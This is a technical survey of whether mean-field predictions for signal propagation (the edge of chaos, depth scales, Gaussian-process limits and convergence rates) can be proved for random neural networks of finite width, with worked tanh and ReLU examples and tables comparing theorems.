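# Can mean-field theory of signal propagation be proved for neural networks of finite width?

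## What does mean-field theory predict, and what would it mean to prove it for a real network?

An artificial neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives from the previous layer and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. Before training, the weights are random, and the engineer chooses only how large they tend to be. In a network with many layers, weights that are too small erase the differences between inputs, while weights that are too large magnify small differences until similar inputs produce outputs with little in common. In both cases, training becomes difficult or fails.

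The mean-field theory of signal propagation predicts where these failures occur. Physicists call a theory "mean-field" if it replaces many fluctuating influences with their average. This one replaces averages over the neurons in a layer with their expected values, which reduces a network with millions of random weights to a recursion in a few numbers. The recursion is exact only if every layer has infinitely many neurons. Real layers often have a few hundred or a few thousand, and mathematicians have proved only some of the theory's predictions for them.

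### A random network and its two settings

In a fully connected network every neuron of one layer feeds every neuron of the next. Let the network have L hidden layers (its depth) with n neurons each (its width). Neuron i of layer ℓ+1 receives the sum

z_i(ℓ+1) = Σ_j W_ij φ(z_j(ℓ)) + b_i,

where j runs over the n neurons of layer ℓ. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The weight W_ij sets how strongly neuron j acts on neuron i, and the bias b_i is a constant that the neuron adds whatever the input is. The activation function φ acts on each neuron separately. Without it the whole stack would collapse into a single linear map. Two common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone.

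At initialisation, all weights and biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The weights have variance σ_w²/n and the biases have variance σ_b². Dividing by n keeps a sum of n terms on the same scale at every width. Once φ is fixed, σ_w² and σ_b² are the only settings left.

### Where infinite width comes in

Follow one input through the network and record its signal size q, the mean square of the pre-activations in a layer. Hold layer ℓ fixed and let only the weights and biases leading into layer ℓ+1 be random. Each new pre-activation is then a sum of independent Gaussians with fixed coefficients, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance

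σ_w² · (1/n) Σ_j φ(z_j(ℓ))² + σ_b².

The neurons of layer ℓ+1 are exactly independent of each other at any width. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) uses this to simulate finite networks without storing any weight matrices.

What still varies from network to network is the average of φ² over n neurons. For large n it should lie close to its expected value. Write Z for a standard Gaussian variable and put the expectation in place of the average, and the result is the first mean-field recursion:

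q(ℓ+1) = σ_w² E[φ(√q(ℓ) Z)²] + σ_b².

That replacement is the only approximation. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues derived the recursion for deep networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). They justified the replacement by "self-averaging", an assumption from the physics of disordered materials that, in a wide layer, the spread of values across the neurons of one network matches the spread of a single neuron's value across many random networks. They did not prove this, but they checked it against simulated tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer and found good agreement.

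Two inputs work the same way. Both pass through the same weights, so their pre-activations at a neuron are jointly Gaussian, and their covariance contains the average of φ(z_j)φ(z_j′) over neurons. Replacing that average by its expectation gives the rule for the inner product p of the two signals (the mean over neurons of z_i z_i′):

p(ℓ+1) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)] + σ_b².

Here u and u′ are Gaussians with the variances and the correlation that the two signals have in layer ℓ. Dividing p by the square root of the product of the two signal sizes gives the correlation c, which is 1 when the signals are identical. With more than two inputs, the same rule applies to every pair. The table of all signal sizes and inner products is called the kernel, and mean-field theory updates it layer by layer.

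In simulations by Poole and colleagues, signal sizes often settled within about four layers, while correlations took about twenty. We can therefore set q to its steady value q* and treat the correlation as a one-dimensional dynamical system, c(ℓ+1) = f(c(ℓ)).

### Order, chaos and the line between them

Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point of f. What matters is whether nearly identical inputs move towards it or away from it. Let δ_j be the small difference between the two pre-activations at neuron j. After the activation function it has become roughly φ′(z_j)δ_j. The biases cancel in the difference, and averaging as before shows that the squared distance between the two signals grows or shrinks in each layer by the factor

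χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* Z)²].

This growth factor is also the slope of f at c = 1. When χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where distances shrink, correlations tend to 1, and a deep network returns almost the same output for every input. When χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate. For tanh, the correlation between any two distinct inputs then settles at the same value below 1, regardless of their initial similarity. Poole and colleagues describe this as a competition between strong weights and the nonlinearity, which pull inputs apart, and the biases, which draw them together because they are the same for all inputs.

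The edge of chaos is the set of variances with χ₁ = 1. Caesar gives it in closed form, with the steady signal size as the coordinate along the curve:

σ_w² = 1 / E[φ′(√q* Z)²],  σ_b² = q* − E[φ(√q* Z)²] / E[φ′(√q* Z)²].

For tanh, the curve starts at σ_w² = 1, σ_b² = 0 and runs towards larger values of both. For ReLU, it is the single point σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) proves that the curve exists for a large class of tanh-like functions and gives an algorithm for computing it. These theorems are about the recursion and assume infinite width, so they apply to a real network only as far as the recursion does.

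In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) expand both recursions around their fixed points and find that deviations decay exponentially, as exp(−ℓ/ξ), with depth scale ξ_q for the signal size and ξ_c for the correlation. In the ordered phase ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁, so a growth factor χ₁ of 0.9 gives a depth scale of about 9.5 layers, and one of 0.99 gives about 100. At the edge of chaos, ξ_c diverges while ξ_q stays finite. They then trained networks of many depths on two sets of labelled images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that training worked when the depth was not much larger than ξ_c. This experimental result explains much of the interest in the theory, because a formula in two variances predicted which networks would learn.

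Gradients, which training sends backwards through the network, follow a matching rule in which the mean squared gradient changes by the factor χ₁ per layer. To derive this rule, Schoenholz and colleagues had to make a further approximation by treating the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although a real network uses the same weights for both.

### A worked example

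*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025) places the edge of chaos for tanh with σ_b² = 0.09 at σ_w ≈ 1.39558, so σ_w² is about 1.95. The closed form above gives a steady signal size of about 0.76. Typical pre-activations are therefore a little below 1 in absolute value, where tanh bends noticeably. Each layer multiplies a disturbance in the signal size by about 0.45, so ξ_q is about 1.3 layers.

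The correlation behaves quite differently. Write ε = 1 − c for the dissimilarity of two inputs and expand f around c = 1 to second order:

ε(ℓ+1) = χ₁ ε(ℓ) − κ ε(ℓ)²,  κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* Z)²].

On the edge of chaos the first term leaves ε as it was, and only the curvature of the activation function lowers it. Tamai and colleagues compute κ ≈ 0.233 for this example. Taking reciprocals shows what follows, since 1/ε(ℓ+1) is approximately 1/ε(ℓ) + κ. The reciprocal of the dissimilarity grows by the same amount in every layer, and therefore

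ε(L) ≈ ε(0) / (1 + κ ε(0) L),

which tends to 1/(κL) whatever the starting value. With κ = 0.2335 the formula gives:

| Dissimilarity at the start | After 10 layers | After 100 layers | After 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.0394 | 0.00425 |
| 0.1 | 0.0811 | 0.0300 | 0.00411 |
| 0.01 | 0.00977 | 0.00811 | 0.00300 |
| Limit law 1/(κL) | 0.428 | 0.0428 | 0.00428 |

The first row is the roughest, because 0.5 is not a small dissimilarity. A fifty-fold difference in dissimilarity at the input shrinks to a factor of about 1.4 after 1,000 layers, so even on the edge of chaos a network slowly loses information about how similar its inputs were. The loss is much faster in the ordered phase, where a growth factor of 0.9 would cut a small dissimilarity to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size within 100 layers.

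Hayou and colleagues prove a decay of order 1/ℓ for smooth activation functions and of order 1/ℓ² for ReLU, whose kink changes the power. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) gives a sharper result, that along the edge of chaos the slope of f at the current correlation is 1 − 2/ℓ, with a correction of order log(ℓ)/ℓ². Since that slope is also 1 − 2κε to first order, the two expressions agree exactly when ε is 1/(κℓ). These results again concern the recursion, and they don't establish whether a network with 400 neurons per layer follows the 1/(κL) law down to layer 1,000.

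### Four things that "convergence" can mean

In a layer of n neurons, each average differs from its expected value by a relative amount of order 1/√n, or about 3 per cent for n = 1,000. One such error is harmless, but each layer of a deep network adds a new one and passes it on. The usefulness of a convergence theorem therefore depends on whether the depth stays fixed or grows with the width, and how fast.

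For example, in a linear network with no biases and σ_w² = 1, mean-field theory predicts that the signal size stays constant from layer to layer. In a network of finite width n, each layer multiplies the signal size by the average of n squared standard Gaussians, a random factor with mean 1 and mean square 1 + 2/n. After L layers, the variance of the signal size, relative to the square of its mean, is (1 + 2/n)^L − 1. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) uses the same expression to measure how far the pre-activations are from Gaussian.

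If the depth is fixed, say at 10 layers, and the width grows, the expression behaves like 2L/n and goes to zero. This is the weakest kind of convergence. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) states the general theorem that, at fixed depth, the outputs of a random network become jointly Gaussian across inputs as the width goes to infinity, with a covariance that follows the mean-field recursion. This Gaussian process limit requires only mild conditions on the activation function and holds for every choice of the two variances, including those in the chaotic phase.

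Depth may also grow with the width, but more slowly. In the toy case, the depth L only has to become negligible relative to n; with L = √n, the variance is about 2/√n. The proofs for general networks allow much less depth. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) allows the depth to grow like the cube root of log n, for non-Gaussian weights and any activation function of bounded slope. At that rate, doubling the depth requires raising the width to its eighth power. The restriction seems to come more from the method of proof than from the networks, since Celli also obtains errors of order L/n in several special cases and says that the general result is not sharp there.

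When depth grows in proportion to width, widening the toy network no longer brings the relative variance down to zero. At L = n, it tends to e² − 1, about 6.4. Hanin finds the same dependence on L/n, to leading order in 1/n, for tanh-like networks at their critical setting, and calls L/n the effective depth of the network. Tamai and colleagues simulated the worked example above at widths from 50 to 400 and found that the correlations' departure from the mean-field curve also depends on L/n. A limit can still exist in this regime, but it may differ from the mean-field one. In *The Neural Covariance SDE*, Li, Nica and Roy (2022) let depth and width grow together while adjusting the activation function to the depth. The kernel then stays random and follows a stochastic differential equation (an equation of motion with a noise term), so the mean-field prediction is false in this case and cannot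 be proved.

The most demanding reading requires a bound that is uniform in depth, with one constant for every number of layers. The toy case has no such bound on its relative variance, which grows without limit in L at any width. Absolute error can stay small even when relative error does not. With σ_w² lowered to 0.8 and n = 100, the mean square of the signal size is multiplied by about 0.65 at each layer, so the absolute error is small at every depth while the relative error grows without limit. Agreement on correlations in the ordered phase is similarly uninformative, because network and prediction both end up at 1. *Reservoir Computing meets Recurrent Kernels and Structured Transforms* (Dong, Ohana and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that comes close to uniformity, on condition that each layer's update shrinks the errors from earlier layers. The bound on the accumulated error is then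 at most a fixed multiple of the bound for a single layer. But it holds only with a certain probability, and the allowance for failure adds up over the layers, so at a fixed level of confidence the bound still grows with depth, though no faster than logarithmically. In the worked example, the signal size meets the condition near its steady value, where each layer multiplies a small error by 0.45. The correlation does not meet it, since on the edge of chaos a small error in the correlation survives from layer to layer almost undiminished.

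The Gaussian process theorem guarantees that the discrepancy vanishes as the width grows, but it doesn't bound the discrepancy for any particular network. A bound at a given width, by contrast, is a number that one can compute for, say, width n = 1,000 and depth L = 20. Celli proves bounds of order 1/√n, with explicit constants, on the distance between the distribution of the outputs and the Gaussian one. The rate alone can be misleading, because the constant may grow with depth. If it doubled with every layer, each additional layer would need four times the width to keep the same accuracy, and ten more layers would need about a million times the width. Hanin gives sharp orders in 1/n for the cumulants of a network (statistics that measure its departure from a Gaussian), but the constants depend on the layer, so those estimates alone do not show what happens as the depth grows.

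### The open question

In *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation*, D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent pairs of random inputs through networks with 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons and checked whether the inputs were still distinguishable at the end, repeating the test over a fine grid of the two variances. They tested fully connected networks, convolutional ones (in which a layer applies one filter across all positions of its input) and two kinds of structured random matrix built from Fourier transforms. The boundary between the phases was the same in every case, apart from some deviations at small bias variance. Existing theory does not explain this agreement. By their account, convergence to the mean-field equations has been proved only for fully connected networks, and only under an additional contraction assumption, which in practice means a small σ_w. In simulations, they saw convergence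 much more widely, as long as the activation function was bounded.

In their closing discussion, they take the observed universality to suggest that convergence "can be rigorously proven with far fewer assumptions", perhaps using dynamical mean-field theory, which describes infinitely wide networks that reuse their weights over time. They also expect dynamical systems theory to help explain networks of finite size, where they report a phase boundary with fractal structure.

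If the depth is fixed, the Gaussian process limit already holds without assuming contraction, so the missing proof must concern depths that grow, or bounds that hold at all depths. The experimental evidence is also coarse. A map of where two inputs remain distinguishable tests which side of χ₁ = 1 a network lies on, but it would look much the same if the correlations were some way from their predicted values. There is reason to expect such errors near χ₁ = 1 when depth equals width, as in these experiments.

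"Far fewer assumptions" can refer to any of five, and each enters the derivation at its own point.

- Gaussian weights make every pre-activation exactly Gaussian once the layer before is fixed. With other weights this is only approximately true, by the central limit theorem, and the approximation adds an error of its own.
- Fresh weights in each layer keep the new randomness independent of the signal it acts on. A recurrent network applies the same matrix at every step and loses this independence. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, proves for linear recurrences with complex Gaussian weights that the infinite-width description holds only while the number of steps is small compared with √n. In feedforward networks the corresponding scale is n. For n = 10,000 that is the difference between about a hundred steps and about ten thousand layers.
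- A bounded or smooth activation function limits how much a few extreme neurons can contribute to an average. Tanh is both bounded and smooth, and ReLU is neither. The theorems differ in what they ask for: Dong and colleagues require boundedness, Celli a bounded slope, and Hanin no more than polynomial growth.
- Contraction stops old errors from piling up. It is the assumption that D'Inverno and colleagues single out, and it is awkward because it excludes the edge of chaos, the place where the predictions are most useful.
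- Full connectivity makes each sum run over n independent weights. In a convolutional layer many connections share one weight, so the weight matrix has correlated entries and the neurons of a layer are no longer independent of each other.

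## At a fixed depth, how close is a wide random network to the mean-field prediction?

If the weights are Gaussian and the number of layers is fixed, the mean-field prediction has been proved, and several papers work out how fast the error shrinks as the layer width n grows. The signal sizes and inner products inside one sampled network differ from the kernel by order 1/√n, while the distribution of an output over all draws of the weights differs from the predicted Gaussian by only about 1/n. Both rates follow from how each layer depends on the one before it.

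### A Gaussian layer with a random covariance

Once the pre-activations z_j(x) of one layer are fixed for a finite set of inputs x, those of the next layer are exactly Gaussian and independent across neurons. Every neuron of that next layer has the same covariance between inputs x and x′:

S(x, x′) = σ_w² · (1/n) Σ_j φ(z_j(x)) φ(z_j(x′)) + σ_b².

The matrix S is the finite-width counterpart of the mean-field kernel K. Unlike K, it is random, because it depends on the weights of the earlier layers. *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) calls the layer conditionally Gaussian, because its outputs are Gaussian once S is fixed. Over all draws of the weights, the outputs therefore follow a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible S. Mean-field theory replaces this mixture with a single Gaussian of covariance K, so the whole error comes from the difference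 between S and K.

For example, suppose a ReLU network has one hidden layer, no biases and σ_w² = 2, and its input gives every hidden pre-activation variance 1. Then S is a single number, the average of n independent copies of 2·max(0, Z)², where Z is a standard Gaussian. Each copy has mean 1 and variance 5, so S has mean 1 and standard deviation √(5/n), which is about 22 per cent of the mean at n = 100 and 7 per cent at n = 1,000.

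### From one hidden layer to many

In the first hidden layer, each pre-activation is a sum of fixed input values with Gaussian weights, so it is Gaussian at every width and the neurons are independent. S for the next layer is therefore an average of n independent terms, and it tends to K by the law of large numbers. Radford Neal settled this one-hidden-layer case in the mid-1990s. The central limit theorem also applies directly, because the output is a sum of n independent contributions, one per hidden neuron.

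The argument fails at the second hidden layer, whose neurons are independent only when S is given. S is random and shared by all of them, so if one neuron has an unusually large pre-activation, the others are a little more likely to have one too. The simplest fix is to let the widths go to infinity one after another. With the first layer infinitely wide, S equals K, the neurons of the second layer become independent, and the law of large numbers applies again. Repeating this gives the mean-field recursion layer by layer, but real networks do not have one layer vastly wider than the next.

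In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Matthews, Rowland and colleagues extended Neal's theorem to deep networks whose layers all widen together. Lee and colleagues derived the equivalence of infinitely wide deep networks and Gaussian processes in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), and connected it to the theory of signal propagation.

To get a rate, one has to follow the fluctuations of S. Let M be the average of some function f over the n neurons of a layer. The law of total variance splits its variance into two parts:

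Var(M) = (1/n) E[Var(f(z) | S)] + Var(E[f(z) | S]).

The first part is new sampling noise, of order 1/n. The second part comes from the previous layer. If Var(S) is of order 1/n there, a smooth function of S also has variance of order 1/n. The total is therefore still of order 1/n after any fixed number of layers, though the constant may grow or shrink.

Hanin proved the full version, which Favaro and colleagues restate. At fixed depth, the variance of each entry of S and the gap between its mean and the corresponding entry of K are both at most a constant divided by n. The gap in the mean arises because the next layer's expectations are nonlinear functions of the random S, so its fluctuations do not average out completely. The theorem also shows that the q-th central moment of a layer average shrinks at least as fast as n^(−q/2), as it would if the neurons were independent.

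This proves the mean-field prediction for individual networks. By Chebyshev's inequality, the fraction of networks in which an entry of S differs from K by more than t is at most a constant divided by nt². Most sampled networks therefore have signal sizes and inner products within a few multiples of 1/√n of the kernel's values.

### Why the outputs are closer to Gaussian than the covariance is to the kernel

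If S is 7 per cent too large in one network and 7 per cent too small in another, the first network's outputs spread too widely and the second's too little, but the pooled outputs look almost right.

To make this precise, choose any event B, for example "the output exceeds 2", and let g(S) be its probability under a Gaussian with covariance S. For a single input, expand g around the mean of S, written S̄:

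g(S) ≈ g(S̄) + g′(S̄)(S − S̄) + ½ g″(S̄)(S − S̄)².

The linear term is of order 1/√n in any one network, but it averages to zero over networks. The remaining term, ½ g″(S̄) Var(S), is of order 1/n, and replacing S̄ by K adds another term of the same order. The expansion is valid even for events with sharp edges, provided the covariance is not degenerate, because the Gaussian density then varies smoothly with the covariance.

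Favaro and colleagues turn this into an inequality for one input and one output. They show that the total variation distance between the output's distribution and a Gaussian of variance S̄ is at most 8·Var(S)/S̄². This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. In the ReLU example, the bound is 40/n. They also prove a lower bound, which is about 0.19/n for large n in this example, so the 1/n rate cannot be improved.

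The actual distance lies between the two. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs* (Celli, 2026) gives the first correction for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width n, which multiplies the Gaussian density by 1 + (5/(8n))(x⁴ − 6x² + 3). Integrating the absolute value of the correction gives a total variation distance of about 0.88/n. At n = 100, the covariance is typically off by 22 per cent, but the probability of any event is off by at most about 0.9 percentage points. The rigorous bound at that width is 40 percentage points.

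### The theorems and their rates

The quantitative theorems differ mainly in how they measure distance. Total variation, the strictest about probabilities, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The convex distance is defined the same way, but only for events that are convex sets. The Wasserstein distances measure the average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, with the 2-Wasserstein distance using a root mean square.

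According to *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Basteri and Trevisan gave the first quantitative proof for deep networks with Gaussian weights. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (Celli and Peccati, 2025) summarises their result as a 2-Wasserstein bound that sums 1/√n over the hidden layers. The bound holds for any finite set of inputs and any activation function of bounded slope. Comparing S with K in each network separately, without using the cancellation between networks, would give the same rate.

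Favaro and colleagues brought the error down to 1/n for a single input. For several inputs they proved 1/√n in the convex distance and conjectured 1/n, but they thought a proof by their route out of reach of current techniques. That route was Stein's method, which bounds the distance to a Gaussian by testing an identity that only the Gaussian satisfies. About five months later Trevisan reached 1/n for several inputs in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights are Very Close to Gaussian Processes* (2023), using Wasserstein distances. Celli and Peccati then proved the same rate in total variation. They replaced Stein's method with relative entropy, an information-theoretic measure of how much two distributions differ, and their general inequality shows both sources of error:

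distance ≤ C₃ ‖S̄ − K‖ + C₄ (E‖S − K‖⁸)^(1/4).

The first term is the shift of the mean. The second involves the eighth moment, which is of order n⁻⁴, so its fourth root is again of order 1/n. The constants depend only on K and the number of inputs.

| Theorem | What it compares | Distance | Conditions beyond Gaussian weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | outputs on finitely many inputs | 2-Wasserstein | activation of bounded slope | n^(−1/2) |
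| Favaro and colleagues | one output on one input | total variation, 1-Wasserstein | polynomial growth, K not zero | n⁻¹, optimal |
| Favaro and colleagues | outputs on finitely many inputs | convex | polynomial growth, K invertible | n^(−1/2) |
| Trevisan | outputs on finitely many inputs | all Wasserstein distances | bounded slope, K invertible | n⁻¹ |
| Celli and Peccati | outputs on finitely many inputs | total variation, 2-Wasserstein | polynomial growth, K invertible | n⁻¹, optimal |
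| Favaro and colleagues | the output as a function on a whole ball of inputs | 2-Wasserstein between functions | smooth activation | n^(−1/8) |

"Polynomial growth" here includes a mild smoothness condition that tanh and ReLU both satisfy. The kernel of every layer must be invertible. Celli and Peccati point out that this is a weak requirement if the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. With a positive bias variance, distinct inputs suffice. Without biases, no two inputs may be proportional to each other. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, doubling the input doubles the output, so the second output adds no randomness of its own.

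Favaro et al. and Celli and Peccati also study the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The growth factor χ₁ governs the typical size of these derivatives. Celli and Peccati obtain the rate 1/n for derivatives too, if the joint covariance matrix of the outputs and derivatives is invertible.

The bound in the last row of the table is much weaker than the others. Its exponent is 1/8, so halving the bound requires 256 times the width. The theorem covers infinitely many inputs at once, and nobody has shown that its rate is optimal.

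### Adding the fourth cumulant

Since the error of order 1/n has a known shape, one can put it into the approximation. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, do this for any fixed depth, any finite set of inputs and any fixed number of neurons in a layer. For one neuron, one input and variance 1, their "para-Gaussian" density is

(Gaussian density) · [1 + (κ₄/24)(x⁴ − 6x² + 3)].

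Here κ₄ is the neuron's fourth cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive when extreme values are more common. It equals 3·Var(S), so the outputs' deviation from a Gaussian directly measures how much the covariance fluctuates. Two neurons in a layer are uncorrelated, but they share the same random S, so their joint fourth cumulant, with two values taken from each neuron, is Var(S).

By their theorem, the total variation distance to a Gaussian with covariance S̄ is of order 1/n, and the distance to the para-Gaussian law is of order 1/n². The proof continues the expansion of the previous subsection, and the quadratic term becomes the fourth-cumulant correction. The cubic term leaves an error of order n⁻² rather than n^(−3/2), because the leading fluctuations of an average are symmetric and the third central moment of S is therefore of order n⁻².

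The theorem covers networks without biases and has two conditions. The activation function must be differentiable almost everywhere, up to some order, and grow at most polynomially. The infinite-width kernel must be strictly positive definite on the chosen inputs in every layer up to the one under study.

For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the next terms of the expansion give an upper estimate of about 23/n² for the remaining error. The figures below are leading-order calculations, not rigorous bounds at each width.

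| Width | Standard deviation of S | Total variation error of the Gaussian | Error with the fourth cumulant, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 0.0088 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 0.00088 | 0.000023 |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 0.000088 | 0.00000023 |

Nica and Ortmann also simulated ReLU networks of width 100, with about 17 million samples per layer. In layers 2, 4 and 8, the para-Gaussian curve was closer to the simulated distribution than the Gaussian was, and the Gaussian fit worsened with depth.

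Both parts of the theorem use S̄, the mean covariance at the actual width, not the mean-field kernel K. With more than one hidden layer, S̄ generally differs from K by order 1/n, so adding the fourth-cumulant term but keeping K still leaves an error of order 1/n. Nica and Ortmann therefore give recursions for S̄ and for the covariances of the entries of S that are accurate enough to compute the correction from layer to layer.

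Celli had proved a more general theorem a few months earlier. Her expansion is centred on K, with extra terms that account for the shift to S̄, and its error can be made of order n^(−m) for any whole number m. The higher orders are mainly of theoretical use, because they contain high-degree polynomials that oscillate and can make the approximation worse at small widths.

### Depth, close inputs and single networks

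Unlike most of these theorems, the one in *Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023) states explicitly how its constant depends on depth. Its 1-Wasserstein bound adds a term of order 1/√n for each hidden layer and multiplies that term by a fixed factor for every layer that follows. For ReLU with σ_w² = 2 the factor is about 20, so in a network with ten hidden layers the first layer's term grows by a factor of several hundred billion, which makes the bound too large to be useful for any network one could build. The true error grows far more slowly, roughly in proportion to depth while the depth is small compared with n.

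Nearly identical inputs cause a different difficulty. For two inputs with signal size q and correlation c, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is q(1 − c). The theorems apply whenever the inputs differ, because this eigenvalue is then positive, but their constants involve its inverse. In the tanh example on the edge of chaos, with q near 0.76, 1 − c falls from 0.5 at the input to about 0.039 after 100 layers, and the smallest eigenvalue falls to about 0.03. The general inequality that Favaro and colleagues use for the convex distance then multiplies the error in the covariance by about 250,000. An error in a probability cannot exceed 1, so the inequality is informative only if the covariance is accurate to about four parts in a million.

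Some of this loss is avoidable. Replacing the two outputs with the first output and a rescaled difference does not change total variation. For a smooth activation function and inputs that start close together, the rescaled difference is nearly a derivative, so the theorems for derivatives apply. If the inputs start far apart and merge with depth, one needs a bound on the relative error of 1 − c, and the fixed-depth theorems do not determine how the constant in that bound depends on depth. A Wasserstein bound is not enough here because it limits the absolute error of the outputs, which can be small and still exceed the difference between them.

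The distributional theorems also guarantee little about any one network. A total variation distance of 0.01 still allows one network in a hundred to behave arbitrarily. The number of neurons compared must also stay fixed as the width grows. If all n neurons of the second hidden layer in the ReLU example were independent Gaussians with variance 1, their mean square would have variance 2/n. Because they share a random S, the variance is about 7/n. Both distributions narrow at the same rate, so the total variation distance between them approaches about 0.29 rather than zero as the layer widens. The signal size of a sampled network is an average over the whole layer, so the relevant guarantee is the concentration of S at the slower rate 1/√n.

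Some theorems address the sampled network directly. Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber (2026), in *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube*, study tanh networks whose hidden layers have σ_w² = 1 and arbitrary fixed biases. With probability at least 1 − η, the slope of a single sampled network stays below a bound that does not depend on depth, for all inputs in the unit cube at once. This agrees with the mean-field prediction that χ₁ is at most 1 at this setting, since the slope of tanh never exceeds 1. The required width is

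n ≥ C [L³ n₀² (1 + log n₀) + L² (1 + log(L/η))],

where n₀ is the number of input values and C is a universal constant that they do not compute. For ten hidden layers and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the first term is C times about 4.7 billion. The theorem is also one-sided: it rules out that small differences explode, but it does not show that they shrink at the rate the recursion predicts.

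## Which assumptions about weights, activations and connections can be dropped?

At fixed depth, the weights don't have to be Gaussian. Any independent weights with mean zero, the right variance and enough finite moments lead to the same mean-field recursion, as long as the biases are Gaussian. The activation function can be almost any function that doesn't grow too fast. The assumption that the weights within a layer are independent is harder to drop. Theorems cover random orthogonal matrices and convolutions with many channels, but not the single-channel convolutions and Fourier-based matrices that produced the same phase boundary in simulations.

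### Swapping the weights one at a time

Even if the weights are not Gaussian, each pre-activation is nearly Gaussian once the previous layer is fixed, by the central limit theorem. Lindeberg's exchange argument, a proof of that theorem, bounds the error by replacing the n terms of the pre-activation's sum one by one with Gaussians of the same mean and variance.

Let F be a smooth function of the sum, X the term about to be swapped for a Gaussian Y, and R the sum of all the other terms. Then

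F(R + X) = F(R) + F′(R)X + ½F″(R)X² + a remainder of at most C|X|³,

and the same holds for Y. In expectation everything except the remainders agrees, because R is independent of X and Y, whose means and variances match. Each term is a weight of size about 1/√n times an activation, so a swap costs about n^(−3/2), and n swaps cost about 1/√n. If the weights are symmetric, the third moments match as well. A swap then costs about n⁻² and the total is only 1/n, at least for smooth F.

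A deep network needs more care, because the outputs depend on all n neurons of a hidden layer at once. Bounding every third derivative separately brings in a factor n³, the number of triples of neurons. The argument would then work only if each layer were much wider than the sixth power of the next layer's width. In *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito avoid this by starting at the output and working backwards. When they reach a given layer, all later weights are already Gaussian. Averaged over those weights, F depends on the layer's pre-activations x_i only through

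(σ_w²/n) Σ_i φ(x_i)² + σ_b².

Each neuron contributes a factor of 1/n, so a derivative with respect to three different neurons has a factor of 1/n³, which cancels the number of triples. Each layer therefore adds only a constant times 1/√n to the error.

For one input and Gaussian biases, the total variation error is provably of order 1/√n. The proof requires weights with a finite third moment and a bounded activation function with three bounded derivatives. Without biases, a network with L hidden layers needs an activation function with 3·2^(L−1) bounded derivatives (1,536 for ten layers), a condition that tanh meets but ReLU does not.

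Gaussian biases also affect which distance can be used. If every weight is +1 or −1 times a fixed scale and there are no biases, only finitely many networks exist at a given width, so the output takes finitely many values. Its total variation distance from any Gaussian is therefore 1, however wide the network is. Wasserstein distances do not have this problem.

### What the theorems ask of the weights

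*Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) proves that the output converges to the mean-field Gaussian process as a function on any compact set of inputs. It assumes that all moments of the weights are finite and gives no rate of convergence. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2026) gives a rate for any finite set of inputs. It doesn't require the kernel to be invertible, so the inputs can be proportional to each other. Celli gives a much better rate for general weights, but requires more conditions when there are several inputs.

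| Theorem | Weights | Activation function | Distance | Error at fixed depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanin | all moments finite | derivative of polynomial growth | convergence of the whole function | no rate |
| Celli | enough finite moments | bounded slope | total variation for one input, convex for several | n^(−1/2) |
| *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* | finite third moment, first layer Gaussian | bounded, three bounded derivatives | total variation, one input | n^(−1/2) |
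| Balasubramanian and Ross | more than four finite moments | bounded slope | 1-Wasserstein, several inputs | close to n^(−(1/6)^L) if all moments are finite |

The exponent in the last row shrinks quickly with depth. It is 1/36 with two hidden layers, so halving the bound takes about 69 billion times the width, and 1/216 with three. Balasubramanian and Ross attribute this to their proof, which measures errors in a weaker distance and converts them back at every layer, loosening the bound each time. They presume that the best possible exponent is 1/2, but add that it may not be achievable without conditions on the kernel.

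Hanin also identifies two places where the distribution does matter. One is the biases. Each neuron has only one bias, which is not averaged with anything, so its distribution still affects the limit. If the bias is non-Gaussian, the limiting pre-activation is the sum of a Gaussian and an independent non-Gaussian variable. One could still write a recursion for the signal size, but its expectations would have to be taken over the bias distribution too.

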